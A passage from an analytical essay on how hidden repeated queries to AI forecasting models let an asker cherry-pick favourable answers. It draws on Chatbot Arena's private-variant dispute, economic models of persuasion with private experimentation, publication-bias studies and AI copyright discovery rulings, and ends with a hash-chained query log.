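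A bell curve also has no upper limit, so with enough tries the formula would give any probability the firm wanted. A real model has a finite number of reasonable framings, and one of them gives the highest answer. Suppose that answer is 0.45, and that any framing the bell curve would put higher gives 0.45 instead. A hundred independent tries then have a 59 per cent chance of reaching the limit. A thousand are almost certain to reach it, and further tries after that can't produce a higher answer.

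The spread of the answers matters much more than the number of tries. If σ were 0.1 instead of 0.5, a thousand tries would get the firm only to about 0.26. With σ at 0.5, it could expect to beat that in three tries. If the predictor were coherent, the firm would gain nothing even from a million rewordings.

### Searches that learn

Random rewording is also inefficient. Suppose a framing consists of ten two-way choices, such as whether to ask for a percentage or for odds and whether to put the schedule first or last. Each choice moves the log-odds up or down by 0.158, and the effects add up. Across the 2^10 = 1,024 possible framings, the log-odds have a standard deviation of √10 × 0.158 = 0.5, as before. The firm starts with any framing, changes one choice at a time and keeps each change that raises the answer. After 11 queries it is certain to have found the highest of the 1,024 answers,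 which is 0.55. With 11 random framings, the highest answer would be about 0.36. Real choices interact and real runs vary, so an actual search would take longer, but these 11 queries would cost 8 cents.

Learning how wording affects predictions is more valuable when the model is committed. A researcher who discovers which analysis gave a significant result in one dataset has learned little about the next, whereas a committed model responds to a given wording next year as it does today. If framing effects are similar across questions, as they were when Zhang and colleagues switched between chances of success and failure, then what the firm learns from the tram line will also help it with a bridge, and the firm could sell that knowledge to others.

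A firm with several committed models has more answers to choose from. Suppose there are five, and their typical answers vary around 0.20 with the same standard deviation of 0.5 in log-odds. The firm tries 20 framings on each model, for a hundred queries in total. The most favourable model's typical answer will be about 0.31, and the best of the 20 framings on that model raises it to 0.53. The best of a hundred framings on a single model reached only 0.47.

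### Private tries on Chatbot Arena

A dispute over Chatbot Arena, a public ranking of language models, provides some data on private tries that take little effort. Arena shows visitors two anonymous models' answers to the same prompt and asks which is better. It converts the votes into scores with the Bradley–Terry model, in which model i beats model j with probability 1/(1 + e^(β_j − β_i)), where β is a model's skill. On Arena's scale, a model with a 50-point lead wins about 57 per cent of the time. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that some developers were testing many unreleased variants on the site and publishing only the score of the one they preferred.

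*The Leaderboard Illusion* counted private variants by collecting 5,864 comparisons between January and March 2025 and asking the anonymous models who had trained them. Meta had 27 private variants on the main leaderboard shortly before it released Llama 4, and 16 more on the leaderboard for images. Google had ten. The developers of another 14 private models remained unidentified. According to the paper's conference abstract, a developer with 27 variants then made one model public, which ranked second.

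Singh and colleagues prove that the best of two or more scores is higher on average than a single score whenever the scores vary, whether or not they follow a bell curve. In their simulation, testing 20 variants raised the best score by about 50 points. They also submitted models to the leaderboard itself, where two identical copies of Aya-Vision-8B, a Cohere model, scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of the larger Aya-Vision-32B scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models in between. Most of the team worked at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard.

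Arena, the organisation that runs the site, disputed much of this. It said the gap between the two identical copies is ordinary noise, because their confidence intervals overlap. It objected that the simulated gain depends on how much the variants differ, a number the researchers had picked themselves. It estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 variants and 3,000 votes, which would shrink to zero as new votes came in. It denied favouring anyone, saying that its testing policy had been public since March 2024 and that any developer could submit variants if there was capacity.

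Much of the disagreement about the size of the gain is about whether the variants differ in true quality. With 3,000 votes, chance alone gives a score a standard deviation of 347.4/√3,000, or 6.3 points. For 50 identical variants, Singh and colleagues estimate a gain of 17.7 points, but their approximation, σ√(2 ln N), is too high. The exact factor, m_50 = 2.25, gives 14 points, not far from Arena's figure of 11. If the variants' true quality varies with a standard deviation of 20 points, the same factor gives a gain of 47 points, most of which remains however many votes come in later.

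Arena does not regard this lasting gain as a bias, because a developer who releases the best of 50 variants has released a better model and earned the higher score. This is a fair defence of a leaderboard, provided that the released model is the one visitors tested, although Singh and colleagues worry that developers end up fitting their models to Arena's voters. The defence does not work for forecasts, because choosing the framing that produces the highest probability of an early tram does not make the forecast more accurate. The lasting part of the gain is therefore what misleads investors.

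Singh and colleagues wanted Arena to publish every score permanently, including those of private variants, and to limit how many variants a developer can test at once, for example to three. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation* still allows developers to test several variants and receive the results privately. If a model went through such tests, Arena marks its score as preliminary until enough people have voted on the released version. The new votes remove the luck from the winner's score, but readers can't tell from them how many variants lost.

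### Corrections that need a count

The number of tries matters because the standard corrections for multiple testing depend on it. The Bonferroni correction divides the significance level by the number of tests, so a researcher who runs 20 tests and wants an overall level of 5 per cent accepts only p-values below 0.0025. It works even when the tests are correlated, though it is then stricter than necessary. But it requires an accurate count, since a p-value of 0.004 passes with 12 tests and fails with 13. When a try costs less than a cent, a reader who doesn't know the count can't set a sensible upper limit on it either. Assuming a thousand tests would lower the threshold to 0.00005, and researchers who ran only one test would lose most of their findings.

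The equivalent correction for a reported probability subtracts the expected gain, σ·m_n, from the log-odds. Suppose the firm reports 0.47 and the reader somehow knows that σ is 0.5. If the firm asked once, the correction is zero. If 0.47 was the best of 10 independent tries, the correction lowers it to 0.29. If it was the best of 100, the corrected figure is 0.20, and if it was the best of 1,000, 0.15.

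Correcting for the number of queries can be inadequate even when the count is accurate. The firm that changed one choice at a time could truthfully report that it made 11 queries. Treating its 0.55 as the best of 11 random framings corrects it to 0.35. That is still far above the typical answer of 0.20, because those 11 queries found the best of 1,024 framings. If the firm then used the same framing to ask about a second tram line, it would need only one query. It could report that query in full, and correcting for a count of one would leave the answer unchanged.

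## What a reader can infer when the number of queries is unknown

Even without knowing the number of queries, a reader often knows something about the asker, for instance that the construction firm wants investors to expect an early opening and that queries cost it almost nothing. The reader can use this to estimate how likely the firm was to end up with a favourable answer regardless of the true opening date.

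Economists study this kind of reasoning in models of persuasion. In these models, a sender wants a receiver to do something, such as approve a drug. Whether the receiver should do it depends on a fact neither of them knows yet, called the state of the world. The sender runs tests that bear on this fact and chooses which results to show. The results are verifiable, meaning the sender can hide them but can't invent or change them.

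For queries, the asker is the sender and the reader is the receiver. Answers from a committed model are roughly verifiable, because anyone with access to the model can rerun a published query. The economists don't discuss AI models, so the calculations below about trams and queries extend their work.

Hiding results doesn't help a sender if the receiver knows how many results the sender has. Senders with the best results show them, so the receiver thinks less of those who show nothing. Senders with the next best results then have a reason to show theirs, and this continues until only those with the worst results stay silent. *Private Experimentation, Data Truncation, and Verifiable Disclosure* (Lou, 2023) traces this argument to work from around 1980. The argument fails when the receiver doesn't know how many tests the sender ran, because a sender who shows one result may have no others.

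### When the sender would have given up

*Strategic Private Experimentation* (Felgenhauer and Schulte, 2014) models a sender who can run any number of tests in sequence, at a cost of c each. The two possible states are equally likely at the start, and each test points to the true state with probability p. Persuading the receiver is worth U to the sender, whichever state is true.

The receiver can learn something from a favourable result only if the sender might have given up before getting one. Suppose that p is 7/8 and that one favourable result is enough to persuade the receiver. After one failure, the chance of success on a second test is 22 per cent. If U is 4c, the sender stops there, because 22 per cent of 4c is less than c. A favourable result must therefore have come from the first test, and the receiver can be 87.5 per cent confident in it. If U is 6c, a second test is worth running,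 and a favourable result justifies only 81 per cent confidence. If U is 8c or more, the sender keeps testing until it gets a favourable result, whichever state is true, so the receiver's confidence stays at the initial 50 per cent.

The same evidence is therefore weaker when it comes from someone with more to gain. Felgenhauer and Schulte suggest this is one reason a small group of environmentalists can be more persuasive than a big firm with identical evidence.

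The receiver can respond by asking for more favourable results. A sender who needs several is more likely to give up after a bad start, and bad starts are more common when the state is unfavourable. Felgenhauer and Schulte show that persuasion can then survive hidden testing if the tests are accurate enough. But the receiver has to ask for at least (1 − p)U/c favourable results, because a sender would collect any smaller number even knowing that the state was unfavourable. Persuasion is therefore impossible if tests are free, or if the receiver can look at no more than N results and U is at least Nc/(1 − p).

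For queries, these conditions are very hard to meet. Suppose that a query costs 0.7 cents, as in the earlier example with GPT-6.2 Sol, and that p is again 7/8, which is generous for a forecast. If the line is going to be late, the firm needs eight queries on average for each favourable answer, which cost 5.6 cents. Twenty favourable answers cost it $1.12, so investors can infer nothing from them if the firm stands to gain more than that. If it stands to gain $10,000, investors would have to ask for about 179,000 favourable answers.

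Easy querying does less harm when the asker would be happy to report either answer. Felgenhauer and Schulte analyze a case in which a journal editor would publish a finding in either direction. The researcher keeps testing until one side has enough support, then argues for that side. The cost of a test affects whether the researcher starts at all, but not how much the finding is worth as evidence. For the same reason, a newspaper that would print a forecast of a late tram as readily as a forecast of an early one is more believable than the firm.

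Asking for stronger evidence may also make faking it more attractive. Felgenhauer and Xu (2020), in *The Face Value of Arguments with and without Manipulation*, study a sender who can fake a surprising result as well as search for one. Faking is risky with a committed model, because a reader can rerun the query.

### A stronger test can make up for hidden repeats

Arieli and Stewart (2026) are more optimistic in *Bayesian Persuasion without Commitment*. In their model, tests cost nothing, but outside constraints such as time or the availability of experts limit how many the sender can run. The receiver knows how likely each limit is, but not which one applies. The sender can also design the tests, including how often they give a false positive.

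In the main example, a seller wants a customer to adopt a product that is equally likely to be good or bad. The customer gains 1 from adopting a good product and loses 3 from adopting a bad one, so they adopt only if they are at least 75 per cent sure that it is good. The probability that the seller can run k tests is r(1 − r)^(k−1). If r = 1/2, the seller can run one test half the time, two tests a quarter of the time, and so on, with an average of two.

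The seller uses a test that a good product always passes and a bad one passes with probability r/(r + 2), which is 1/5 here. It repeats the test as often as it can and shows one pass if it has any. At face value, a pass makes the probability that the product is good

1/(1 + 1/5) = 5/6.

But a bad product has several chances to pass. The probability that it fails every time is

(1/2)(4/5) + (1/4)(4/5)² + (1/8)(4/5)³ + … = 2/3,

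so it passes at least once with probability 1/3. A customer who allows for this arrives at

1/(1 + 1/3) = 3/4,

which is just enough to adopt. The seller does as well as if it had publicly committed to a single test and to showing the result. The customer isn't fooled either, though one who needed to be 80 per cent sure and took the pass at face value would adopt by mistake.

When testing is hidden, the seller has to use a stricter test than it would use in public. With a single public test, it could let a bad product pass a third of the time and still leave the customer 75 per cent sure the product is good. If it secretly repeated that test, a bad product would pass at least once half the time, and a pass would leave the customer only 67 per cent sure. In *Bayesian persuasion with private experimentation*, Felgenhauer and Loerke (2017) also let the sender design its tests. They find that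 hidden testing makes persuasion less likely than public testing but gives the receiver better information.

The test has to become much stricter as the number of possible repeats grows. If the seller could run 100 tests on average, the test would have to be one that a bad product passes only once in 201 tries. An asker can't get a query that reliable on demand. The customer in the example also knows how often a bad product passes, but the reader of a query doesn't know how readily its wording produces high answers.

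### When the reader can't guess the sender's capacity

*Bayesian Persuasion with Selective Disclosure* (Dai, Fudenberg and Pei, 2026) studies a sender who runs one test in public and may then run more in private. Drug companies are in this position when they register the trials needed for approval and run others afterwards. A firm that announced one query in advance and then made others in private would be in the same position.

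Their main example has three possible actions and can be restated for the tram line. Investors put in nothing if they think the probability of an on-time opening is below 1/3, $2 million if it is from 1/3 to 2/3, and $3 million if it is higher. Their initial estimate is 1/4. The firm runs a public test that the line always passes if it will open on time and passes two-thirds of the time if it won't. A pass raises the investors' estimate to exactly 1/3, so the firm gets $2 million.

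Now suppose there is a 50 per cent chance that the firm can run one more test in private, and that this test would show for certain whether the line will open on time. The firm would run it and show the result only if it was good, because that would bring in $3 million. If investors see a pass on the first test and then hear nothing more, either the second test went badly or the firm couldn't run one. The probability of an on-time opening falls from 1/3 to 1/5, so they invest nothing, even if the firm had no second test to run.

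The firm can choose a different public test, but this recovers only part of the loss. With nothing hidden, it would raise $1.5 million on average. It can now expect at most about $1.31 million, according to a formula that Dai and colleagues derive for examples of this type. In more extreme examples, the sender loses almost all of its gain over simply revealing the truth. Dai and colleagues show that a similar loss is unavoidable when the receiver thinks many different capacities are possible and the sender could gain by secretly learning more after its best public test. In the January 2026 version of the paper, they add that this still holds if each extra test has a small cost.

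Lou shows that the same problem can arise even if the sender must disclose every result up to some point and can hide only later ones. In Lou's example, a professor who wants a pay rise can secretly run one more test after a good result and mention it only if it goes well. To be believed, the professor needs a first test that bad research passes 1 time in 16 instead of 3 times in 8.

If the receiver knows exactly how many private tests the sender can run, the loss disappears. Suppose everyone knows that the firm can run three. After the public test, it runs three uninformative tests, such as coin tosses, and publishes all of them. Investors then know that the firm has no capacity left for a hidden test, so they can take the public result at face value. Dai and colleagues prove that a sender with a known capacity always does as well as one who could promise to run no further tests. If the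 receiver is almost certain of the capacity, the sender can do almost as well.

### Why the two papers reach different conclusions

Part of the difference comes from the examples. Arieli and Stewart's customer can only adopt or not adopt, so a seller who has persuaded the customer gains nothing from another test. The tram investors have a third option, so a firm that has raised $2 million still has a reason to try for $3 million. Dai and colleagues call a belief credible if the sender couldn't do better by revealing the truth in any state that is still possible. By this definition, the customer's 75 per cent is credible and the investors' 1/3 is not.

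The papers also differ in what the receiver may believe after a surprise. Suppose the investors expect no second test, and the firm suddenly produces proof that the line will open on time. Arieli and Stewart's main result allows the investors to believe anything then, even that the line will be late. A firm that expects to be disbelieved has no reason to look for proof in secret, so its silence isn't suspicious. Dai and colleagues require the investors to accept the proof. When Arieli and Stewart add a similar requirement, their result needs an extra condition. If the sender cares only about what the receiver does, this condition is equivalent to Dai and colleagues' credibility requirement, and the two papers largely agree.

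Arieli and Stewart point out that the requirement would make no difference if no test could completely rule out a state. Forecasts meet this condition, since no answer from a predictor proves that a tram line will open. Formally, then, readers of a forecast could dismiss any surprising new answer. But it would be odd to ignore very strong evidence only because it was unexpected, so Dai and colleagues' warning still seems relevant.

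The public test matters less, since Dai and colleagues say that nearly all of their results would hold without it, as long as the sender can run at least one private test. In Arieli and Stewart's model all testing is private, so the seller needs a stricter test to offset its own selection.

### Repeated answers from one model

All of these models assume that test results are independent given the state. For example, if a line is going to be late, one misleading result doesn't make another more likely. Repeated queries to a committed model violate this assumption. If the model overestimates the line's chances of being on time because its training data contained too many press releases, it will probably do so in every framing.

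Suppose that a model leans towards either yes or no on each question, that its leaning is right 70 per cent of the time, and that its answer to any single framing matches its leaning 90 per cent of the time. If yes and no start out equally likely, one yes raises the probability that the line will open on time to 66 per cent. The table compares further yes answers from this model with answers from independent sources that are each right 66 per cent of the time. It assumes that the asker hides nothing.

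| Yes answers, none hidden | Independent sources | One fixed model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 66.0% | 66.0% |
| 2 | 79.0% | 69.5% |
| 5 | 96.5% | 70.0% |
| 20 | over 99.9% | 70.0% |

Extra answers from the fixed model show which way it leans, but not whether it is right. Asking for a larger number of favourable answers, the receiver's remedy in Felgenhauer and Schulte's model, therefore stops helping almost immediately. A reader who has to be 75 per cent sure, like Arieli and Stewart's customer, could never become that sure from the fixed model's answers, even if the asker were completely honest. Answers from other models or new documents about the line could help, though both give the asker something else to select.

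The economists' reasoning fits better if the unknown fact is the model's leaning, meaning how it typically answers. If the asker picks framings at random, the model's answers are close to independent given that leaning. Hidden queries then reduce what the reader can learn about the leaning, and the reader can learn no more about the tram from the answers than from knowing the leaning itself.

### What a known limit on queries is worth

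A known limit on the number of queries can restore some of the value that a reported answer loses when other queries are hidden. In the same example, suppose the asker tries new framings until one returns a yes, then reports only that answer. The reader knows the maximum number of tries but doesn't see the earlier ones.

| Known maximum | What one reported yes is worth |
|---|---|
| 1 | 66% |
| 3 | 61% |
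| 10 | 54% |
| 100 | 50% |

With a maximum of 100 queries, a yes is almost certain whichever way the model leans, so the reader learns almost nothing from it. The reader keeps more than two-thirds of the original 16-point gain if the maximum is three, even without seeing the hidden queries.

The asker can do better by using up the allowance, as in Dai and colleagues' model. If the first of three permitted queries returns a yes, the asker can use the other two on sums such as two plus two and publish all three. The reader then knows that the asker didn't get a no first, and puts the probability at the full 66 per cent. An asker who got a no before the yes has only one query left for a sum. The reader sees that one query is missing, assumes its answer was unfavourable, and goes back to 50 per cent. If two are missing, the probability falls to 34 per cent. Once some askers publish all their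 permitted queries, the others can't hide unfavourable answers by leaving them out.

An exact count of queries is useful even if the asker doesn't use up the allowance. If the reader knows that the asker put the question to the model three times and sees only one yes, they can assume that the other two answers were no. The inference is less exact when the answers are probabilities, but a limit on the number of queries still helps. In the earlier example, if the reader knew that the firm could try at most 10 random framings, they would never have to correct its 0.47 to below 0.29.

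A count of the queries, or a cap on them, can therefore be useful even if the queries stay private. A firm may have good reasons not to publish its contracts or the questions it asked about them. Someone other than the asker, such as the company that runs the model, would have to certify the number.

The number also has to cover every way of reaching the model. A cap of three queries per account means little if the firm can open 50 accounts or download the weights and run the model itself. Even if the cap held for one model, the firm could practise on a similar one and save its three official queries for the wording that worked best. Herresthal (2020) raises a similar concern that drug companies may respond strategically to rules that make all their trials visible. A cap also doesn't stop the firm from giving the model one-sided evidence, which it can do in a single query.

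## What record an unreported query leaves

Anyone who certifies how many queries a firm made has to count them from some record. A clinical trial needs patients, money, an ethics committee's approval and often a filing with a regulator, and each of these produces documents that the researcher doesn't control. A query takes seconds and needs nobody's permission. With most hosted models, somebody usually still has a record of an unreported query, at least for a while, but the reader normally can't see it.

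### Counting studies that nobody published

Turner, Matthews and colleagues (2008), in *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy*, counted unpublished trials using the files of the US drug regulator, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). A company must register with the FDA every trial it intends to use to support an application to market a drug, and must then report the results using the methods set out in advance in its protocol. The researchers searched the medical journals for 74 trials of 12 antidepressants approved between 1987 and 2004, and wrote to the manufacturer when a search failed. They found no publication for 23 of the trials, which had involved 3,449 patients.

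The FDA considered 38 of the trials positive, and 37 of these appeared in journals. It considered the other 36 negative or questionable. Of those, 22 never appeared, 11 appeared with what the team regarded as a positive conclusion, and 3 appeared as not positive. In the journals, 94 per cent of trials therefore looked positive, compared with 51 per cent in the FDA's files, and the drugs' average effect looked 32 per cent larger.

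That doctor saw no trace of the missing trials either. For the eight older drugs, Turner and colleagues worked from paper copies of the FDA's reviews, which other researchers had obtained under the Freedom of Information Act. *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy* (Turner, Cipriani and colleagues, 2022) found more open reporting for newer antidepressants, but still a clear gap. Journals published all 15 positive trials with conclusions that matched the FDA's, but did so for only 7 of the 15 negative ones.

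Such a count doesn't require a regulator. Franco, Malhotra and Simonovits (2014), in *Publication Bias in the Social Sciences*, followed up 221 experiments from 2002 to 2012 in the archive of TESS, a programme that runs survey experiments for social scientists on representative samples of Americans. The archive listed every experiment the programme ran. About 60 per cent of the experiments with strong results were published, compared with 20 per cent of those with null results, and researchers never wrote up 65 per cent of the null results. The team found no trace of more than 100 experiments outside the archive and had to email the researchers to ask what had happened.

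Both counts were possible because the researchers had needed something from an organisation that kept a list. Without such a list, unreported studies can't be counted. Abrams, Libgober and List (2020), in *Research Registries*, note that nobody can observe the full set of experiments that economists have started. Ethics boards approve many of them, but the approvals aren't public.

### Analyses leave less behind than studies

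These counts cover whole studies, whereas Gelman and Loken's problem concerns choices made within a study. Franco and colleagues often couldn't tell which analyses the researchers had intended, because the proposals weren't public and many experiments had numerous conditions and outcomes. So they relied on the researchers' own descriptions of whether the results were significant.

The FDA's files were more informative because the protocols named each trial's main outcome. Turner and colleagues could see that the 11 articles with unduly positive conclusions had each presented a different result as the main one. Nine left out the planned outcome altogether. But this kind of check requires a filed plan, and Abrams and colleagues found that roughly 90 per cent of trials in the main economics registry had no analysis plan.

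An unreported query is more fairly compared to a discarded regression than to a clinical trial, and it often leaves more of a record than the regression does. A researcher who runs a regression on a laptop and discards the result may leave a line in a script, or nothing, while a query to a hosted model puts the question and the answer on the provider's computers.

### Where the record might be

Suppose the construction firm tried 50 wordings of its question about the tram line and reported one answer. The other 49 queries could have left records in several places.

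| Place | Who can read it | How long it lasts | What it shows about purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| The firm's own devices and chat history | The firm | Until the firm deletes it | Often a lot, if it includes notes and emails as well as queries |
| The provider's servers | The provider, within its own rules | Depends on the product, the contract and what the user deletes | Wording, order and timing, but not which answer the firm reported |
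| An intermediary, such as an employer's gateway or an app that passes queries on | Whoever runs it | Depends on the intermediary, which may store nothing | The same as the provider's record, if it stores the text |
| Billing records | The firm, the provider and their accountants | Often years, because of tax and accounting rules | Almost nothing beyond the amount of use |
| The firm's own computer, with downloaded weights | The firm | May never exist | Whatever the firm chose to save |

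A court can order disclosure of any of these records that still exist, but an investor reading the firm's brochure normally cannot see them.

Lawsuits give some idea of how long providers' logs can last. In May 2025, a court in California ordered Anthropic to hand over a sample of exchanges with its Claude models, some of them from September 2023. OpenAI still had ChatGPT conversations from December 2022 when a court ordered it to produce them in late 2025. But both companies were defendants, and a party to a lawsuit has to keep relevant evidence, so these logs may have been kept longer than ordinary ones.

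Whether the sample included a query also depended on the product used. The law firm Anderson Kill notes that OpenAI's sample left out temporary chats, deleted chats and those from its Enterprise product. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to Appeal Ruling to Turn Over ChatGPT User Logs* (2025) reports that the order also didn't affect customers who use the API, which lets software query the models. A company that wanted to try a thousand wordings automatically would probably use the API, so its queries would not have been in the sample.

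Billing records last longer but contain less detail. At the earlier price of 0.7 cents per query, a thousand attempts add $7 to the bill. If the firm spends $10,000 a month on the same model for other work, nobody would notice the extra 0.07 per cent. With a flat monthly subscription, the bill might not change at all. A bill is more useful if the firm opens a separate account for the forecast. A total of 7 cents would then show that the firm made no more than about ten queries of that size from that account, though it could have made others elsewhere.

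When someone runs the model locally, there may be no outside record of any query. If the developer of a committed model publishes the weights, readers can rerun the reported query for as long as they like without having to trust the provider, but the asker can also download the weights and search privately for a favourable wording. Keeping the model on the provider's servers preserves a possible record of the search, but every reader then depends on the provider for access.

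Even a full history wouldn't show for certain why the firm made the queries. The firm could have worded one question fifty ways to find a high number, or to check responsibly how much the model's answers varied. The order of the queries might offer a clue, for instance if the firm stopped as soon as it saw 70 per cent. But an investor doesn't need to know the motive, because comparing the figure in the brochure with the 50 answers is enough to show whether it was typical.

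### Lawyers' unsuccessful prompts

Copyright lawsuits against AI companies have tested whether an opponent can obtain hidden queries. In *Tremblay v. OpenAI*, a group of authors alleged that OpenAI had trained ChatGPT on their books without permission. Their complaint included ChatGPT's summaries of the books and some of the prompts. OpenAI called these results "preferred, cherry-picked", according to Duane Morris' *California Federal Court Rejects AI Class Action Plaintiffs' Cherry-Picking* (2024). It asked for all the other prompts and outputs from the plaintiffs' tests, along with the account settings and the names on the accounts. Presumably a provider with millions of users can't easily find an opponent's queries without knowing which accounts to search.

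Magistrate Judge Robert Illman granted the request in June 2024. He treated the test results as closer to bare facts than to legal strategy, and held that the authors had given up protection for the rest by using some of them. eDiscovery Today's *Prompts and Outputs Must Be Produced Court Rules* (2024) reports that he also accepted that OpenAI couldn't reproduce the negative results without the exact wording. OpenAI had the model but couldn't learn from it what the authors had asked.

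District Judge Araceli Martínez-Olguín reversed the order in August 2024. US courts protect "work product", material a party prepares because of a lawsuit, and protect lawyers' opinions more strongly than facts. According to eDiscovery Today's *Motion for Relief in Prompts and Outputs Production Order Granted* (2024), the judge found that the prompts contained the lawyers' "mental impressions and opinions about how to interrogate ChatGPT". OpenAI could get such material only by showing that those impressions were at issue in the case and that its need was compelling, and it had shown neither. The authors still had to disclose the prompts behind the results they relied on, as Akin Gump's *Court Protects AI Prompt Testing as Work Product in Copyright Suit* explains. The case has since moved to New York and was in discovery in April 2026.

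The ruling protects the lawyers' choice of prompts, which is what a sceptical reader would most like to see. The choice reveals how the lawyers thought about getting the output they wanted, and the judge saw that as a reason to keep it private.

The US District Court for the Northern District of California reached a similar result in *Concord Music Group, Inc. v. Anthropic PBC* (2025). Music publishers had accused Anthropic of training Claude on song lyrics. They disclosed the 4,659 exchanges they relied on, and Anthropic asked for the rest of their exchanges with Claude. The publishers claimed that Claude reproduced lyrics easily and on a massive scale, and Anthropic replied that this argument "fails if those successes required hundreds of unsuccessful attempts". Magistrate Judge Susan van Keulen refused the request as too broad. The publishers had so far cited their prompts only as examples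 of infringement, and it wasn't yet clear what evidence they would use to show that Claude reproduced lyrics easily. She left Anthropic free to make a more specific request.

If Claude reproduces a song's lyrics once, it has done so regardless of any unreported failures, although those failures weaken any claim that such outputs are common. A forecast is much more like the claim about how common an output is. Investors take a reported 70 per cent as the model's estimate for the tram line, not as evidence that some wording can produce that figure, so learning of 49 lower answers would change their minds.

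### The *New York Times* and 20 million conversations

The *New York Times* sued OpenAI in December 2023, and Exhibit J of its complaint showed ChatGPT producing near-verbatim passages from the paper's articles. In a February 2024 filing quoted by The Decoder's *The New York Times allegedly paid someone to hack OpenAI's models*, OpenAI responded that the *Times* had paid someone to "hack" its products and that the results had taken "tens of thousands of attempts". The *Times* denied hacking anything and said the first few words or sentences of an article were enough to get such results, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Refutes OpenAI’s Claim of Hacking ChatGPT Prompts* (2024).

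OpenAI ran the servers that answered these prompts, yet it was still asking for them two years later. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Seeks NYT's Prompts, Consultant Deposition in AI Lawsuit* (2026) reports that in March 2026 OpenAI urged the court to make the news organisations produce the prompts and outputs behind Exhibit J, and to let it question the consultant who had worked on the exhibit. OpenAI evidently didn't regard its own logs, whatever they contained, as a substitute for the *Times*'s records.

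The news organisations wanted OpenAI's logs for a different purpose, to find out how often ordinary users received their articles. Magistrate Judge Ona Wang (2025), in *In re OpenAI Inc. Copyright Infringement Litig*, recounted that she had learned of the deletion issue in January 2025 and had at first refused to order wholesale preservation. In May she ordered OpenAI to preserve logs that it would otherwise have deleted, so for a time a lawsuit between other parties determined how long a user's deleted queries lasted. OpenAI's *Reporting the facts about the New York Times’ lawsuit*, an openly partisan account, says the company fought the preservation demand and has restored users' control over their chats.

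Wang later ordered OpenAI to produce 20 million conversations, a random sample from December 2022 to November 2024 with identifying details removed. The Decoder's *OpenAI ordered to turn over 20 million ChatGPT chats* reports that she also considered them relevant to OpenAI's defence, because OpenAI accused the *Times* of manipulating the evidence. OpenAI wanted to search for relevant conversations and hand over only those. District Judge Sidney Stein upheld Wang's order in January 2026, and OpenAI complied. According to Data Privacy and Security Insider's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026), Stein reasoned that users had given OpenAI their conversations voluntarily and that nobody disputed OpenAI's right to keep them.

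A sample like this can show what is common, but it is a poor way to find one asker's hidden queries. OpenAI's *Memorandum of Law* (2025) argued that, by the plaintiffs' own admission, only 0.001 to 0.006 per cent of the 20 million conversations, or 200 to 1,200, might support the claim behind Exhibit J. Even if the share is that small, it doesn't show how many attempts the *Times* needed. Few ordinary users begin by pasting in the opening of an article, so verbatim copying could be very rare in general use yet quite easy to produce with the right prompt.

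The court in the Anthropic case chose its sample size with the same kind of question in mind. To estimate a rate p to within a relative error e at 95 per cent confidence, the standard formula requires about

n = 1.96² (1 − p) / (p e²)

records. Both sides accepted an expected rate of 6 in 100,000, and the judge settled on an error of about 11.3 per cent, which gives 5 million exchanges. About 300 of them should be relevant. That is enough to estimate a rate across all users, but suppose that a sample includes one conversation in every thousand and that the construction firm made 100 hidden queries, each in a separate chat. The chance that the sample contains even one of them is 1 − 0.999^100, or about 10 per cent. With names removed, a reader who found one would also struggle to connect it to the firm.

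In March 2026, Wang ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million output logs from before it installed a filter to stop ChatGPT reproducing protected texts, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026). ChatGPT is not a committed model, so once OpenAI had changed it, nobody could recover its earlier answers by asking again, and the old logs became the best evidence of them. If a committed model remains available, a reader can regenerate its answers but can't recover the list of queries the asker made.

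The news organisations in the *Times* case have also asked the court to penalise OpenAI for deleting conversation logs and hiding its search tools, according to Law360's *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight*. OpenAI, in turn, says the *Times* secretly deleted evidence of its own use of OpenAI's models. These are opponents' allegations, but they illustrate that outsiders must trust whoever holds a log unless it is tamper-evident, meaning that they can detect later changes to it. *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (Rijo, 2026) reports that in early November 2026 the court had yet to rule on the main dispute, which is whether copyright law allows OpenAI to train on the articles.

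### What investors could obtain

Investors who sued the construction firm over a misleading forecast might have more success obtaining its queries than OpenAI had obtaining prompts in *Tremblay*. Inside Class Actions' *A Closer Look the Discoverability of Artificial Intelligence Prompts* (2026) interprets the recent US decisions as depending on whether the prompts count as lawyers' work product, a protection for material prepared in anticipation of litigation or for trial. Queries that the firm made while writing a brochure would normally fall outside that protection, so the reasoning in *Tremblay* would help the firm little. The firm would have a stronger claim to secrecy if its lawyers had made the queries when they anticipated a dispute.

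Work-product protection can also block a subpoena to the AI provider. In a lending dispute, one side subpoenaed OpenAI for the prompts, uploads and outputs of an opponent who was representing himself. A judge blocked the subpoena in June 2026 on work-product grounds, according to The Law Reporters' *Judge Blocks Bid to Access ChatGPT Records*.

A lawsuit also comes late. The investors may have no reason to suspect the forecast until the tram line misses its opening date, and by then the firm may have deleted its chat history and the provider its logs. Investors who are still deciding whether to invest have no grounds to sue. They can ask the firm for its queries, but they can't easily check that it has handed over all of them.

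## What a query log can and cannot prove

If the construction firm gives investors a log of its queries about the tram line, they can use cryptography to check easily that nobody has altered the entries since a certain date. They also need to know that the log includes every query, which they can't check from the log itself. Producing a complete log, meaning one that provably contains every query the firm made, requires somebody other than the firm to see all the queries.

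### A log with four entries

The basic tool is a hash function, which turns a text of any length into a short string of fixed length. SHA-256, a widely used one, returns 32 bytes. The same text always gives the same hash, changing one character gives a completely different hash, and nobody knows how to find two texts with the same SHA-256 hash. Publishing a hash therefore commits the publisher to a text without revealing it.

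A toy function makes the steps easy to follow by hand. It combines two numbers and keeps the last three digits of the result:

H(a, b) = last three digits of 31a + 57b.

Anyone could defeat this function in minutes, but a log built with SHA-256 has the same structure. Suppose the firm tries four wordings and gets 41, 47, 55 and 70 per cent.

1. **Hash each query with its answer.** A real hash would cover the full wording, the attached documents, the settings and the answer. In the example, the number of the wording stands for the query. The first entry's hash is H(1, 41) = 368, because 31 + 2,337 = 2,368. The other three are 741, 228 and 114.
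2. **Chain the hashes.** Each link combines the previous link with the next entry's hash, starting from 0. This gives H(0, 368) = 976, then H(976, 741) = 493, H(493, 228) = 279 and H(279, 114) = 147. The final link depends on every entry and on their order.
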